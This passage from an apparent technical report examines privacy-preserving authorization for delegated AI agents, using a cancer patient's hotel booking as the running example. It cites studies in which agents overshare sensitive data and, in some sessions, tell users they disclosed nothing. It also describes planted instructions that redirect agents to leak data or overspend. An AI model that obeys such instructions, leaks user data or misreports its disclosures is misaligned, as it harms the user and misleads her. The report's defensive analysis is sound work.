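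This requires a circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications that carry out the check. The patient's phone would feed her credential into a circuit that hashes the document, verifies the bank's signature, reads the relevant claims and checks the phone's own signature. C would receive a proof that every step worked, without seeing the signatures or the document.

Frigo and shelat built this system, Longfellow, at Google, and report that presenting a credential takes 1.2 seconds on a phone. *Longfellow*, a technical profile of the system, gives about 60 milliseconds for an ECDSA signature alone, so most of the time probably goes into hashing and reading the document. Checking an ordinary SD-JWT takes 0.12 to 0.14 milliseconds, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026). A delay of about a second is acceptable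 for one hotel booking, but less so for hundreds of price requests.

In return, the bank can't recognize a credential it issued, even if C shares its records. *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) quotes a text on the EU's planned digital identity wallet that calls zero-knowledge proofs "the only viable mitigation" for this kind of tracking, because credentials based on salted hashes can't fully prevent it.

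Longfellow's published times are for one credential. The proof for the patient's booking would take longer because it covers a delegation chain, with three signatures to verify as well as B's key.

### Credentials that also hide the agents

Delegatable anonymous credentials are designed for such chains. A holder can pass on a restricted version of a credential, and the last holder can use it without revealing who the earlier holders were. Chase and Lysyanskaya showed in 2006 that this was possible, but their credentials grew too fast with each hop to be practical. In 2009, Belenkiy and colleagues introduced proofs that the next holder can randomize to look new before adding another proof. With this method, credentials grew only in proportion to the number of hops.

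*PCC* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs that followed. A 2017 version by Camenisch, Drijvers and Dubovitskaya was much more practical because it avoided general-purpose proofs, but it gave each new holder the keys, signatures and attributes of everyone earlier in the chain. In the patient's case, B would see the whole chain, although C would learn nothing about it. A 2023 design by Mir and colleagues hides identities better and keeps the credential's signature at a constant size, but its presentations still grow with every hop.

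In PCC, short for Proof-Carrying Credentials, each agent passes on a proof in place of the chain. For the patient's trip, it would work as follows:

1. The bank issues her phone a credential with a proof that the bank signed it.
2. The phone signs a delegation to A's assistant. It creates a new proof that the bank's proof was valid and that the delegation only narrows the credential.
3. A's assistant does the same for B, proving that the phone's proof was valid.
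4. B proves to C that its own credential is valid and covers the booking.

The last proof covers the whole history, but B never receives the patient's key, her signature or her $900 limit, and it can't tell how many agents came before A. B still knows its own $600 limit and its list of hotels, and it may be able to guess the clinic from the hotels.

C doesn't learn from the proof which assistant the patient uses. B's identity is harder to hide, because A2A requires C to authenticate the agent that calls it.

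Wang and colleagues tested chains of up to 16 hops on a fast desktop computer. The final proof was the same size for every chain length, and each additional hop took about the same time. Their conventional version would take about nine seconds for the trip's two delegations, plus the time for B's final proof. A version intended to resist quantum computers would take about two seconds for the delegations, but its final proof is more than 20 times as large. The patient's phone would probably be slower than the desktop. The security proofs depend on strong assumptions about the underlying proof system.

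PCC would need changes to enforce her budget. Its delegation step checks that the new permissions are a subset of the old ones, which works for a list of hotels. To confirm that $600 is less than $900, the circuit would have to compare the numbers at each hop, or A would have to express the limit as a list of permitted amounts.

### Two proposals for AI agents

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) presents a prototype in which an agent proves to a gateway that its plan satisfies a policy. The gateway sees an identifier for the agent, a hash of the plan, a one-time number and a timestamp. The plan, the agent's secret key and the attributes that the policy checks stay hidden. The proof circuit has just 531 constraints, or arithmetic conditions.

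The prototype works, but it covers much less than the patient's booking: it has one agent and one gateway, with no user's grant and no delegation chain. The agent's identifier is public, so a gateway could link the agent's requests. The published formula hashes the plan without a salt, so a gateway could guess a simple plan. The paper also distinguishes proving that a request is allowed from proving that an agent later carried out that same request. This distinction matters little for the hotel, since C both checks the proof and makes the booking.

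*Authorization Without Disclosure* (Hasbini, 2026), a self-published proposal, addresses the patient's problem much more directly. The user signs a fingerprint of her authorization without disclosing the document. An agent then proves to C that the action is within her limits, that no intermediary has widened them, and that the authorization is still in force, so C learns only whether these conditions hold.

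This design hides the authorization better than it hides the user. C checks the user's signature on the fingerprint openly, so it would see the same fingerprint whenever an agent used that authorization and could recognize her public key across authorizations. The fingerprint also goes into a public log that shows which authorizations derive from which.

Hasbini gives sizes and times but says the reference implementation is still under construction, so these figures are best read as estimates for the complete system. The other figures in the table come from tests, but on different hardware and for different statements, so they give only rough orders of magnitude.

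| Work | Statement proved | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna | A hidden number fits in 32 bits | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| *Longfellow* | A phone holds a valid ID credential | 1.17 s | 0.68 s | About 300 KB |
| Wang and colleagues, conventional | Every delegation is valid | 4.4–4.8 s per hop | About 36 ms | 7.3 KB |
| Wang and colleagues, post-quantum | Every delegation is valid | 1.03 s per hop | 3.8 ms | 157.9 KB |
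| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | One agent's plan satisfies a policy | 352 ms, including program startup | 309 ms, including program startup | 805 bytes |
| Hasbini | An action is within a sealed authorization | No figure | 40–60 ms for all checks (estimate) | 100–200 KB (estimate) |

### Trust in the bank, and the size of its customer base

All these proofs depend on an issuer that the verifier trusts. If the bank certified people who don't exist, or a thief stole its signing key, B could invent a patient with a $5,000 grant and prove that the suite was within it. The fraud would also be harder for C to notice, because 500 bookings by one fake customer would look like 500 unrelated proofs. Like vouching, these proofs therefore favor large, established issuers.

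As with SD-JWT, C can see which bank issued the credential, so a patient has less anonymity if the issuer is small. If a local credit union has issued only 60 of these credentials, C has 60 candidates before it considers the dates or the room. Anonymity depends on how many customers use the system, so even a large bank offers little in its first weeks of issuing credentials.

The proof could also hide which bank issued the certificate. B would move the bank's key to the hidden inputs and prove that the key belongs to one of, say, 300 banks on C's approved list. The BBS prototype in *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* doesn't support this, and the extra check would make a circuit larger. C also wouldn't know which bank to complain to about a false certificate.

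### Support in phones, protocols and standards

The secure chips in today's phones generally support ECDSA but not the pairing-friendly curves that BBS requires. A phone can run BBS in ordinary software, but the key is then easier to steal. Developers working on a standard based on Longfellow told the IETF in 2026 that the need for device binding and compatibility with older systems rules out BBS-type schemes for their uses. They also called it irresponsible to deploy new elliptic-curve cryptography now, because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break it. The quantum objection also applies to Bulletproofs, which Hasbini excludes for that reason.

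Longfellow has made the most progress toward general use. Google's *Longfellow ZK* says it supports JSON Web Tokens as well as digital ID documents, and in September 2025 it listed two independent security reviews as under way. ISRG, the nonprofit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, has written its own version, which its partners plan to add to a European identity wallet. In September 2026, Google donated the library to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe, as Shelat (2026) announced in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private digital world*. These projects focus on people proving facts about themselves, such as their age. A wallet that supports this may not be able to prove that a chain of agents stayed within a budget.

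The agent protocols also lack a standard place for a proof. Gopalakrishna added a place for one to both MCP and A2A and ran it in a working system, but a hotel that hasn't adopted the same extension could not process the proof. The two companies must also agree on the same circuit, because a proof for one set of rules is useless under another.

### Conditions in ordinary language

A circuit can compare $450 with $600, find a hotel in a list or check that a date falls within a range, but it can't determine whether a room is "comfortable for someone who tires easily". It can check whether a room is "refundable" only if the patient's grant and the hotel's offer define the term the same way, for example as free cancellation until 6 p.m. the day before.

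A company could have a language model judge the room and then prove that the model ran correctly. But Gopalakrishna cites a proving time of about 15 minutes for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Such a proof would show only that this model produced this answer. The answer could still be wrong or result from an instruction planted in the hotel's description.

Settling the vague parts before signing is more practical. A's assistant could turn the patient's request into a step-free room, a maximum distance and a list of ten hotels, and her phone could show her those terms for approval. The circuit would then enforce exactly what she signed. If the assistant had misunderstood her and she didn't notice, the proofs would still be valid for a booking that didn't meet her needs.

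## Purpose categories compared with free-text descriptions of intent

A proof can show hotel C that a room is within the patient's limits, but B's agent still has to decide what to tell C about why she wants the room. It can forward her own words, write a summary or choose a purpose category from a fixed list. Free text helps an agent find a suitable room and notice a request that makes no sense. A category reveals less, but C can check a request against it only if both companies agree on what it permits.

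### The same request in three versions

The patient might tell her assistant:

> I start chemo at the cancer clinic on May 12. Find me a quiet room close by for three nights, no stairs, because I'll be exhausted. My doctor may move the date, so I have to be able to cancel. I can't spend more than $900, train included.

The assistant might summarize this as:

> Guest needs a quiet, step-free room near the clinic from May 12 to 15, with free cancellation because a medical appointment may move.

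A label would shorten the reason to "travel booking, refundable". The dates, the area and the need for step-free access would go in separate fields, because C can't find a room without them.

| Version | What the hotel agent can infer | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's own words | She has cancer, when treatment starts, how she expects to feel, and the most she can spend | Whether the booking fits her situation, if a person or a language model reads the text |
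| The assistant's summary | She probably has a serious illness, and her dates may change | The same, with less context and only if the summary is accurate |
| The label | She is travelling and wants to be able to cancel; the other fields may suggest more | Whether the request is for travel and the rate is refundable, if both companies define these terms the same way |

The summary leaves out "chemo" and the budget, but a clinic and a medical appointment suggest much the same thing. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The assistant sends the cancer center's full name and address to a weather service that needs only the city. Software that looks for personal data often misses this because a hospital's name doesn't look like a phone number or an email address. Leaks are also often paraphrased.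 *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) classified leaks by detection method and found that 82% were reworded facts rather than exact copies or data in recognizable formats.

A more careful summary would treat each detail separately. *Minim* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the contents of a user's screen. It scores how sensitive each element is and how much the task needs it, then keeps, generalizes or removes the element. For the patient, it might keep the dates, replace the clinic with a neighborhood and delete the appointment. The result would be close to the label and its separate fields.

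### How many bits a label reveals

The rarer a label is, the more it reveals. If a fraction p of all requests have a certain label, that label reveals:

log₂(1/p) bits

Each bit halves the number of people who could have sent the request. If k labels are equally likely, each one reveals log₂ k bits, so a label from a list of 16 reveals 4 bits. But a label that appears on 1 request in 1,000 reveals about 10 bits, however short the list is. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 bits, because 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion.

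In real lists, some labels are used much more often than others. Suppose 90% of hotel requests have the label "leisure or business", and 15 other labels share the remaining 10% equally. The label then reveals an average of only 0.86 bits per request, less than the result of a coin toss. But "medical travel", one of the 15, appears on 1 request in 150 and reveals 7.2 bits. The company that designs the list could therefore report a low average even though the patient loses much more privacy than most guests.

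A hotel also starts with far fewer than 8 billion candidates. If 100,000 people ask for rooms in the city that month, a label that appears on 1 request in 1,000 narrows the group to about 100, and the other details in the request narrow it further.

The number of bits doesn't measure harm. If C already knows that half the people who want step-free rooms beside the clinic are patients, the label "medical travel" adds only one bit, but C has now been told about her illness instead of having to guess.

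The patient's agent should therefore choose the most common label that still permits the booking. "Travel booking" is better for her than "medical travel", unless "medical travel" gets her something she wants, such as a patient discount.

Free text contains far more information than a purpose category. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English has roughly one bit of information per letter, and the patient's message has nearly 200 letters. Most of that information reflects her choice of words, not who she is. But hardly anyone else would write the same message, so two hotels that received it could match their records.

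### What made existing purpose lists useful or empty

Hospitals already use purpose codes when they request medical records from each other. HL7, which sets standards for health data, has codes such as `TREAT` for treatment, `ETREAT` for emergency treatment and `HPAYMT` for payment. These codes are informative because different rules apply to different purposes. Under US health privacy rules, a hospital can generally share records for treatment without asking the patient. It usually has to send only the minimum necessary, but not when another provider needs the records to treat the patient.

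But a code with such valuable consequences also gives requesters a reason to misuse it. In 2024 Epic, a medical records company, alleged that some customers of the data company Particle Health had claimed to need records for treatment when they wanted them for something else. Particle disputed this and later sued Epic. The code alone could not settle the dispute, because it doesn't prove that the requester is treating the patient.

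The Data Privacy Vocabulary, from a community group at the web standards body W3C, arranges purposes in a hierarchy. A company can define a narrow purpose under a broader one, so software that doesn't recognize the narrow term can still use the broad one. This could help the patient, since her grant could state a narrow purpose while B shows C only the broader one. But the vocabulary describes data use and doesn't specify what a hotel agent may do. A term as broad as "service provision" would fit almost any request B made.

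The best-known purpose labels are probably the advertising ones in cookie pop-ups across Europe. The trade body IAB Europe has a standard list of them, with entries such as "Create profiles for personalised advertising". The pop-up records the user's choices in a string of code that advertising companies can read. This makes the labels easy to exchange, but it doesn't ensure that users understand them or that companies follow them. In 2022, Belgium's data protection authority found the information in these pop-ups too generic and vague for people to understand what would happen to their data. In 2024, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the string is personal data when a company can link it to an identifier such as an IP address (C-604/22).

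Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension mentioned earlier, replaces a broad permission with structured details. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell published it as RFC 9396 in 2023. Every entry must have a type, and the type determines which other fields are allowed. Two companies could define a type for hotel bookings like this:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "hotel_booking",
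      "locations": ["https://hotel-agent.company-c.example"],
      "actions": ["quote", "reserve", "cancel"],
      "rooms": 1,
      "refundable": true
    }
  ]
}
```

If B uses this authorization to ask for eight rooms or a non-refundable rate, C's software can refuse without knowing why the patient is travelling. An authorization server must also reject a type it doesn't recognize, so a company can't invent a label and expect others to accept it. But every industry has to agree on its own types. The extension has no common field for stating a reason, and neither does the agent context in Raut's transaction tokens. Free text can still get in through individual fields. For example, a payment type may include an unstructured note to the payee, where an agent could write "hotel for chemo".

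The health codes and the structured requests are useful because a label changes what the recipient may do. *DelegateGuard* (2026) combines the two ideas for agents by turning the user's authorization into a grant that lists a purpose along with permitted data, operations, destinations and further delegations. Agents that pass the grant on can narrow any of these but can't widen them. In one example, an agent summarizes a confidential contract clause, and a planted instruction tells it to send the data to an outside address. Software outside the language model blocks the transfer because the address isn't a permitted destination. The purpose "summarize" alone would not have blocked the transfer, since an agent can summarize a clause and then send it anywhere.

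### What agents send when nobody restricts them

A short list of labels protects the patient only if her agents don't include the full details in another field. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents often would include them.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion site, an online store and a site for software developers. Each task came with an invented chat, email or note that mixed relevant information with private facts the task didn't require. At least one model leaked such a fact in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a discussion post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A simple explanation consistent with this result is that an agent has more room to overshare in a long message, but the tasks differed in other ways too, so this isn't a direct test of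 text against labels.

Knowing the rule was not enough, either. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini whether it should share the private facts, its privacy score was 89%. When it carried out the tasks, it kept them private only 54% of the time. (The comparison in the paper gives 34% for the second figure, but the main results list that number as the model's task success.)

Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday requests, such as emailing a manager to ask for a day off, and examined the data the models sent to tools. Between 81% and 88% of the models' tool calls included sensitive data that the tool didn't need. All three models included the user's "severe anxiety and panic attacks" in the email to the manager. Explicit privacy instructions with examples reduced the share to 36% for the best model and 76% for the worst. With only 20 requests, these percentages are rough, but all three models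 clearly shared sensitive data unnecessarily.

*AgentLeak* comes closest to the patient's delegation chain. El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, in which one agent coordinated the task and delegated part of it to another. A typical scenario had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task required only three. Five models produced 4,979 usable runs:

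- Messages between agents leaked data in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for the final answers to users.
- In 41.7% of runs, the final answer was clean but the agents had leaked data to each other or into shared memory.
- Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large.

A patient who sees a tidy booking confirmation therefore can't conclude that her agents kept her illness to themselves.

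The overall rate is uncertain, because messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs in a smaller test without attacks. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the main test, but attacks can't explain it, because their own breakdown gives a rate of 69.3% for main-test runs without attacks. The finding that messages leak more than final answers is more reliable, because it held for all five models. The agents all belonged to one system, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would leak less to another company.

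All three studies relied mainly on models from 2024, and newer models may do better. Still, *PrivacyFlow* (October 2026) found that most leaks happened at steps where the agent completed its task but told the recipients too much, so a test of whether the booking succeeded would miss these leaks.

Users can't rely on the agent's own report of what it disclosed, either. *AgentTell* (2026) examined what browser agents reveal through their choices, even when they write nothing. For example, an agent that opens the help page for a particular subscription plan shows which plan the user has. In 34.5% of 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. Choosing "medical travel" from a hotel's menu could reveal the patient's reason for the trip in the same way. Yet agents often avoided such choices when a general alternative existed. In 88.1% of sessions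 involving a health provider, they entered the information manually. A hotel could help by offering a general option that leads to the same rooms.

### What it costs to send less

Withholding data can make a task fail. The table compares tests of different ways to limit what agents send, including two tests by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *MNC*. The privacy measures differ, so only the before and after figures within each row are comparable.

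| Test | Method | Privacy, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 246 web tasks with GPT-4o | Privacy instructions with worked examples | Kept data private: 63.8% to 91.5% | 45.5% to 41.5% |
| El Yagoubi and colleagues, 120 scenarios | Software masks fields that the recipient doesn't need | Leaks between agents: 31.5% to 2.4% | 78.6% to 73.9% |
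| Li and Xu, 20 tasks on simulated services | Software rewrites each tool call | Exposure score fell 81–92% in a separate test of 307 calls | 16 of 20 gave an equivalent result |
| Xu and colleagues, 600 runs with three small models | Agents send the least revealing message that is sufficient | Attacker's gain in accuracy from reading internal messages: 32.6 to 3.5 points | 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, 400 cases that depend on private facts | The same | Forbidden disclosures: 58.4% to 4.2% | 86.5% to 68.4% |

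The two tests by Xu and colleagues explain much of the variation. In their method, the application prepares several messages, such as a full explanation, a summary and a bare result. Software discards those that don't give the recipient enough to do its job and sends the least revealing of the rest. For example, a scheduling agent would send a free time slot but not why the user is busy at other times. Task success rose in the general test, perhaps because the small models worked better without irrelevant details. It fell sharply where the recipient needed evidence derived from the private facts.

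A trusted broker recovered much of that loss by receiving the private facts, doing the calculation and returning only the result. Success rose to 80.4% and forbidden disclosures fell to 1.6%, although the system had to use the broker in 41.6% of cases. Company A could play this role for the patient by checking hotels against her medical needs and telling B only which ones are suitable.

All four failures in Li and Xu's test involved maps. The software had removed an address because it was sensitive, but the map service needed it to give directions. B can usually avoid this problem by searching around a nearby street instead of the clinic.

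Li and Xu also report that every rewritten call stayed valid, but "valid" here means only that a call had the right format and the required fields. Their exposure scores count only details that the software detected, and in its basic configuration it missed more than half of the direct identifiers, such as email addresses. A rule that permits only certain fields is safer than a filter that looks for sensitive words, because the rule blocks any detail that has no field, including those a filter would fail to recognize.

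### The case for forwarding the patient's words

An agent can do a task better if it knows the reason for it. *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long research tasks, requires the main agent to brief each helper as if it were a new colleague, explaining why the subtask matters, what the agents already know and what they have ruled out. If B knew that the patient would be exhausted, it might look for a hotel with an elevator and meals in the room, although she hadn't asked for either. If B had only the label "travel booking", it would have no reason to look for them.

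Free text can also expose a mismatch. If the text describes one patient who needs three nights near a clinic, and B asks for eight rooms in another city, a reader would notice the discrepancy, even though the purpose label fits both requests. Surapani and colleagues therefore include the task among the facts a system should establish before it lets an agent act, along with whose authority the agent is using and under what constraints. In Muruaga's experiment, described earlier, comparing actions with a declared task prevented many attacks.

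Labels can conceal a harmful purpose, which is the most serious objection to them. Suppose a man wants the hotel room next to his former partner, who is hiding from him. His assistant could truthfully label the request "travel booking, refundable". If it passed on his own words instead, the hotel might refuse the booking and warn her.

### Who can vouch for the reason

That example depends on the man's words reaching the hotel, but neither he nor his agents have to pass them on. If hotels began to reject certain reasons, people with bad intentions would soon give acceptable ones. The hotel has only the sender's word for the reason, whether it arrives as a sentence or a label. Raut's draft sensibly addresses a similar problem by forbidding services to base decisions on the session numbers that agents report about themselves.

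Requiring a free-text description of intent would make honest users give up some privacy with every request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents told to keep something private often reveal it when they justify their actions. A hotel that demanded a reason for each booking would collect many accounts of illness, divorce and job interviews, but perhaps very few admissions of bad intent.

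A is better placed than C to judge the user's reason, because he has already told A's assistant what he wants. A can also refuse a dangerous request before sending anything outside its systems. But C would have to trust A, as it would any intermediary that vouches for a user, so C should also have its own rules about which actions it allows. For example, it can refuse to reveal where another guest is staying, or to assign a room next to hers without her consent, whatever reason the user gives.

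Some sellers need to know the purpose of a purchase. A pharmacy, for example, can't sell a restricted medicine to everyone who selects "medical use". A detailed description from the customer wouldn't solve this problem either, because the pharmacy needs a prescription, which is evidence from someone other than the buyer.

The patient's phone could show her the text "Travel booking, refundable: request prices, reserve one room, cancel it" and sign the label together with those permissions. C could then detect if B had changed the label or asked for something it doesn't cover. The signature would prove what she approved, but she could still have lied about her purpose. She could also sign a free-text description, but C would have to decide whether "close by" includes a hotel two miles away, and an attacker could plant instructions for C's agent in the text. *Privacy Preference Controls for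 Agentic Systems* describes software firewalls that make outgoing user data more general and convert incoming messages to a task-specific structure. A label from a fixed list fits easily into such a structure.

A label can also limit what happens to a message after it is sent. Xu and colleagues attach a purpose, a recipient and an expiry time to each message, along with rules about forwarding, logging and storage. They compared this with a filter that sent the same words but could not enforce the rules. Forbidden uses succeeded in 99.9% of attempts with the filter and 0.4% with their system. The result depends on software that controls every channel the message passes through. A can't run such software at the hotel, so the rules there would be only a contractual promise, like PAP's ban on keeping the patient's name.

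### Giving details only when someone needs them

The choice between a label and free text doesn't have to be final. B can begin with the label and supply details as the booking progresses:

1. **Price request:** Ten hotels receive the dates, the area, the type of room and the label "travel booking".
2. **Authorization:** Only C, whose offer B has chosen, receives the proof that the patient approved this room and price.
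3. **Reservation:** Her phone sends her name to C.
4. **Questions:** If C asks whether she needs help with luggage, her assistant gives an answer she has approved in advance, or asks her.

*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to testing. It evaluates whether each private detail was necessary when the agent sent it, not just at some point. Li and Xu propose adding a `required_context` field to agent protocols, which would let a hotel state at the start what information it needs. As in PAP, the patient's assistant could then avoid hotels that ask for too much.

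Questions create their own risks, because the hotel decides what to ask. In *GapLeak* (2026), agents that lacked information they needed searched sources they had no permission to use, and manipulated instructions on a website then got them to disclose what they found. Telling the agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced the leaks, and it lowered task success. If a hotel asked for "the medical reason for flexible cancellation", the assistant might search the patient's email for an answer. Ordinary software should therefore match each question to a list of approved answers that the model can't extend. *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 7,852 samples in which an outside model tries to extract both the details a task needs and those the user has protected.

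A refusal can reveal as much as an answer. If the assistant is asked about medical needs and says "no" for healthy customers but declines to answer for patients, C will soon learn that declining indicates a medical need. To prevent this, the assistant has to decline for everybody, or at least for enough healthy customers to make a refusal uninformative.

The privacy risk from small answers also adds up. Xu and colleagues tested a version of their system with a budget for the total estimated risk of all messages in a task. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 1.0 increased task success from 42.1% to 56.7%, but it also increased the attacker's advantage from 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. Doubling the budget from 1.0 gave the attacker another 1.4 points and didn't improve task success. Under such a budget, a hotel that keeps asking questions after it has enough information to make the booking should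 eventually get no more answers.

The assistant can fall back on asking the user, but that defeats part of the purpose of having an assistant. *PrivacyFlow* found that consulting users improved privacy, but doing so often took away much of the agent's autonomy. Hotels tend to ask the same few questions, such as when a guest will arrive and whether she needs parking. If the patient approved answers to these once, her assistant would seldom have to interrupt her during treatment.

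## Spending limits, revocation and disputes when the user is hidden

C can confirm that one room is within the patient's limit, but the limit also has to hold for everything her agents buy. Suppose a planted instruction leads A's assistant to show the same $900 grant to ten sellers, and each charges $900. If the sellers can't link the requests, every check succeeds and she owes $9,000. Each seller has checked its own price, pᵢ, but the patient wanted to limit the total:

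- What each seller checks: pᵢ ≤ $900
- What the patient meant: p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ ≤ $900

A serious objection to hiding the user is that whatever stops sellers from recognizing her also stops them from adding up her spending. An agent can exceed a spending limit even without an attack. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. Three purchases fit within the limit and a fourth exceeds it, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

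### One running total

A party that hears of every purchase can keep the total. For the patient, this could be her bank or A's vouching service, which already subtracts earlier spending before it signs a statement. This central counter also has to reserve money:

1. When B submits C's $430 offer, the counter reserves the $430 before it signs.
2. When C confirms the booking, the counter records the money as spent.
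3. If the signed statement expires unused, the counter releases the money.

Without the reservation, two requests arriving together could both be checked against the same $600, and the counter would approve two $430 rooms. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe this weakness in ordinary payment limits. Their company's protocol therefore reserves the money before issuing a single-use credential. Muruaga's budgets depend on a similar precaution because his result assumes that the system decides on one action at a time, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*.

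The counter must be online for every purchase, and it learns when the patient spends money and how much. It doesn't have to learn where, because B could send it a salted hash of C's offer, which C could then compare with its own copy. Refundable rooms make it harder to hide the hotel from the counter, which should restore the $430 only if C confirms the cancellation. Otherwise B could invent a cancellation. C's signature on the confirmation would normally show the counter which hotel the patient had booked.

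The card industry is considering a shared service of this kind. EMVCo, which writes specifications for card payments, has drafted a framework for "Intent Services", where companies could register a customer's instructions and look up their current state. The framework is meant to complement signed evidence such as Verifiable Intent, which can't show by itself how much of a budget remains. PYMNTS dates the draft to September 1, 2026, and notes that nobody has to adopt it yet. Such a service could enforce the grocery budget, but it could also become a record of what millions of people have told their agents to buy. Its effect on privacy would depend on which details each company could retrieve.

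### Authorizations that work once

The patient could avoid a counter by dividing her money in advance. Her phone might sign three single-use authorizations, for a $300 train ticket, a $450 room and $150 of local transport. Each names one seller, which accepts it only once. The total can't exceed $900, and the sellers don't have to consult anyone. But if the room costs $460, B can't take the extra $10 from the train money.

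Naming one seller also means the hotel must be chosen before the phone signs the authorization. If the phone signed a $600 authorization for each of ten hotels, B could spend $6,000. The phone could wait to sign until B had chosen C, but it would have to be online at that moment.

### Serial numbers from a hidden key

An authorization that any seller can accept needs a serial number, so that sellers can detect a second use. An ordinary serial number would let the issuer recognize the patient. The electronic cash that cryptographers designed in the 1980s avoided this with blind signatures. Compact e-cash, which Camenisch, Hohenberger and Lysyanskaya proposed in 2005, instead derives the number from a secret key that the issuer never sees. For the patient's grant, the formula could be:

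serial = F(k, m)

Here k is the secret key, m is a random number in the signed grant, and F is a function whose results look random to anyone without k. The phone gives C the serial number and a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the number correctly from a key the bank certified and a grant the patient signed. The same grant always produces the same serial number, while the grant for her next trip produces an unrelated one. The value m has to come from the grant, because an agent that could choose m could give itself a new budget at any time.

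Sellers can check a shared list of used numbers before they accept a payment. This prevents overspending, but the list must be online. Its operator sees random numbers, which seller checked each one, and when.

Alternatively, sellers can accept payments offline and compare numbers later. In that case, each payment also includes a tag that identifies the payer only if she pays twice:

tag = u + R·v

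Each tag is u + R × v, where u is the payer's identity, v is another secret derived from the key and the grant, and R is a number that differs for each seller. Suppose u is the patient's customer number, 8841, and v is 2,310. If R is 3 at C and 5 at hotel D, the two tags are 15,771 and 20,391. They differ by 4,620, which is twice v, so anyone with both tags can calculate v and then u. In real systems the arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime number, so a single tag would fit any customer.

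Identifying the payer after a double spend works well when the payer is the one who cheated. With delegation, A's assistant might spend the grant twice and expose the patient, who did nothing wrong. The tag should therefore identify the company whose agent holds the key. Offline detection also comes too late to prevent the loss, so it helps only if somebody can recover the money.

### Credentials for a fixed number of uses

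A single serial number permits only one purchase. To allow n purchases, the phone adds a counter, i:

serialᵢ = F(k, m, i), where 1 ≤ i ≤ n

The proof shows that i is within the range without revealing i. The patient's $900 could be split into 18 units of $50, and a $430 room would use nine of them. Spending a nineteenth unit would require either a number outside the range, which would make the proof fail, or a number that a seller has already seen.

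Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a draft extension of Privacy Pass, use this idea to limit web traffic. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) proposes such limits for AI agents. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an early draft, explains why a limit for each agent is useful. A company may vouch for a huge number of subscribers, only a few of whom visit a particular site, so a limit on the whole company would hardly restrain any one of them.

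sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) as a way for each website to limit use of its own service. If ten hotels each allow three requests, an agent can make 30 in total. ARC is therefore better suited to limiting price requests at each hotel than to enforcing a budget across several hotels.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), another draft, are closer to what the patient needs because they hold a balance. Her phone would show a single-use serial number, prove that the hidden balance is at least $430, and receive a new token for the remaining $470. According to Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo*, the server can't tell which user is spending. The old token stops working once used, so an agent can't spend the same balance twice. However, all ten hotels would have to rely on the same server, which would have to be online for every purchase.

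| Remedy | What the seller learns | What others learn | Who must be online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central counter | That this purchase fits the budget | The counter learns amounts and times, and often the seller | The counter |
| Single-use authorization for a named seller | The amount set aside for it | Nothing, if the phone signs it | Nobody, if the patient divides the budget in advance |
| Hidden-key serial number, checked at once | A random number | The list operator learns which seller asked, and when | The shared list |
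| Hidden-key serial number, compared later | A random number | The payer's identity, but only after a second use | Nobody at the time of purchase |
| Credential for n uses | One random number for each unit | The same as for a single serial number | The shared list, to prevent overspending |
| Token with a hidden balance | That the balance covers the price | The server learns the amount and time | The server |

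### AP2 relies on the agent to avoid paying twice

In AP2, `payment.amount_range` limits each payment, while `payment.budget` limits the total spent under one mandate. The budget works together with `payment.agent_recurrence`, which could, for example, let an agent pay once a month, up to 12 times. To check the budget, a company must add each new payment to what the agent has already spent under that mandate. The patient's digital wallet already holds her identity, so it can do this without giving C any more information. But companies have to build the counter that tracks this spending, and FARIGATE says its software records both constraints but doesn't yet enforce them.

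For a single purchase, AP2 lets the shopping agent present another open mandate only after it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one. If C rejects the booking, the assistant can try D. If C accepts, AP2 has the assistant itself narrow the mandate, usually so far that the assistant can't use it again.

The weakness is that the agent has to restrain itself, even though AP2 treats it as a potential attacker. AP2 does, however, require companies to protect the receipts from tampering by the language model. Ordinary software around the model could hold the signing key and refuse to sign again without a genuine rejection. This would help against a planted instruction, but not if company A were dishonest or had written the software badly.

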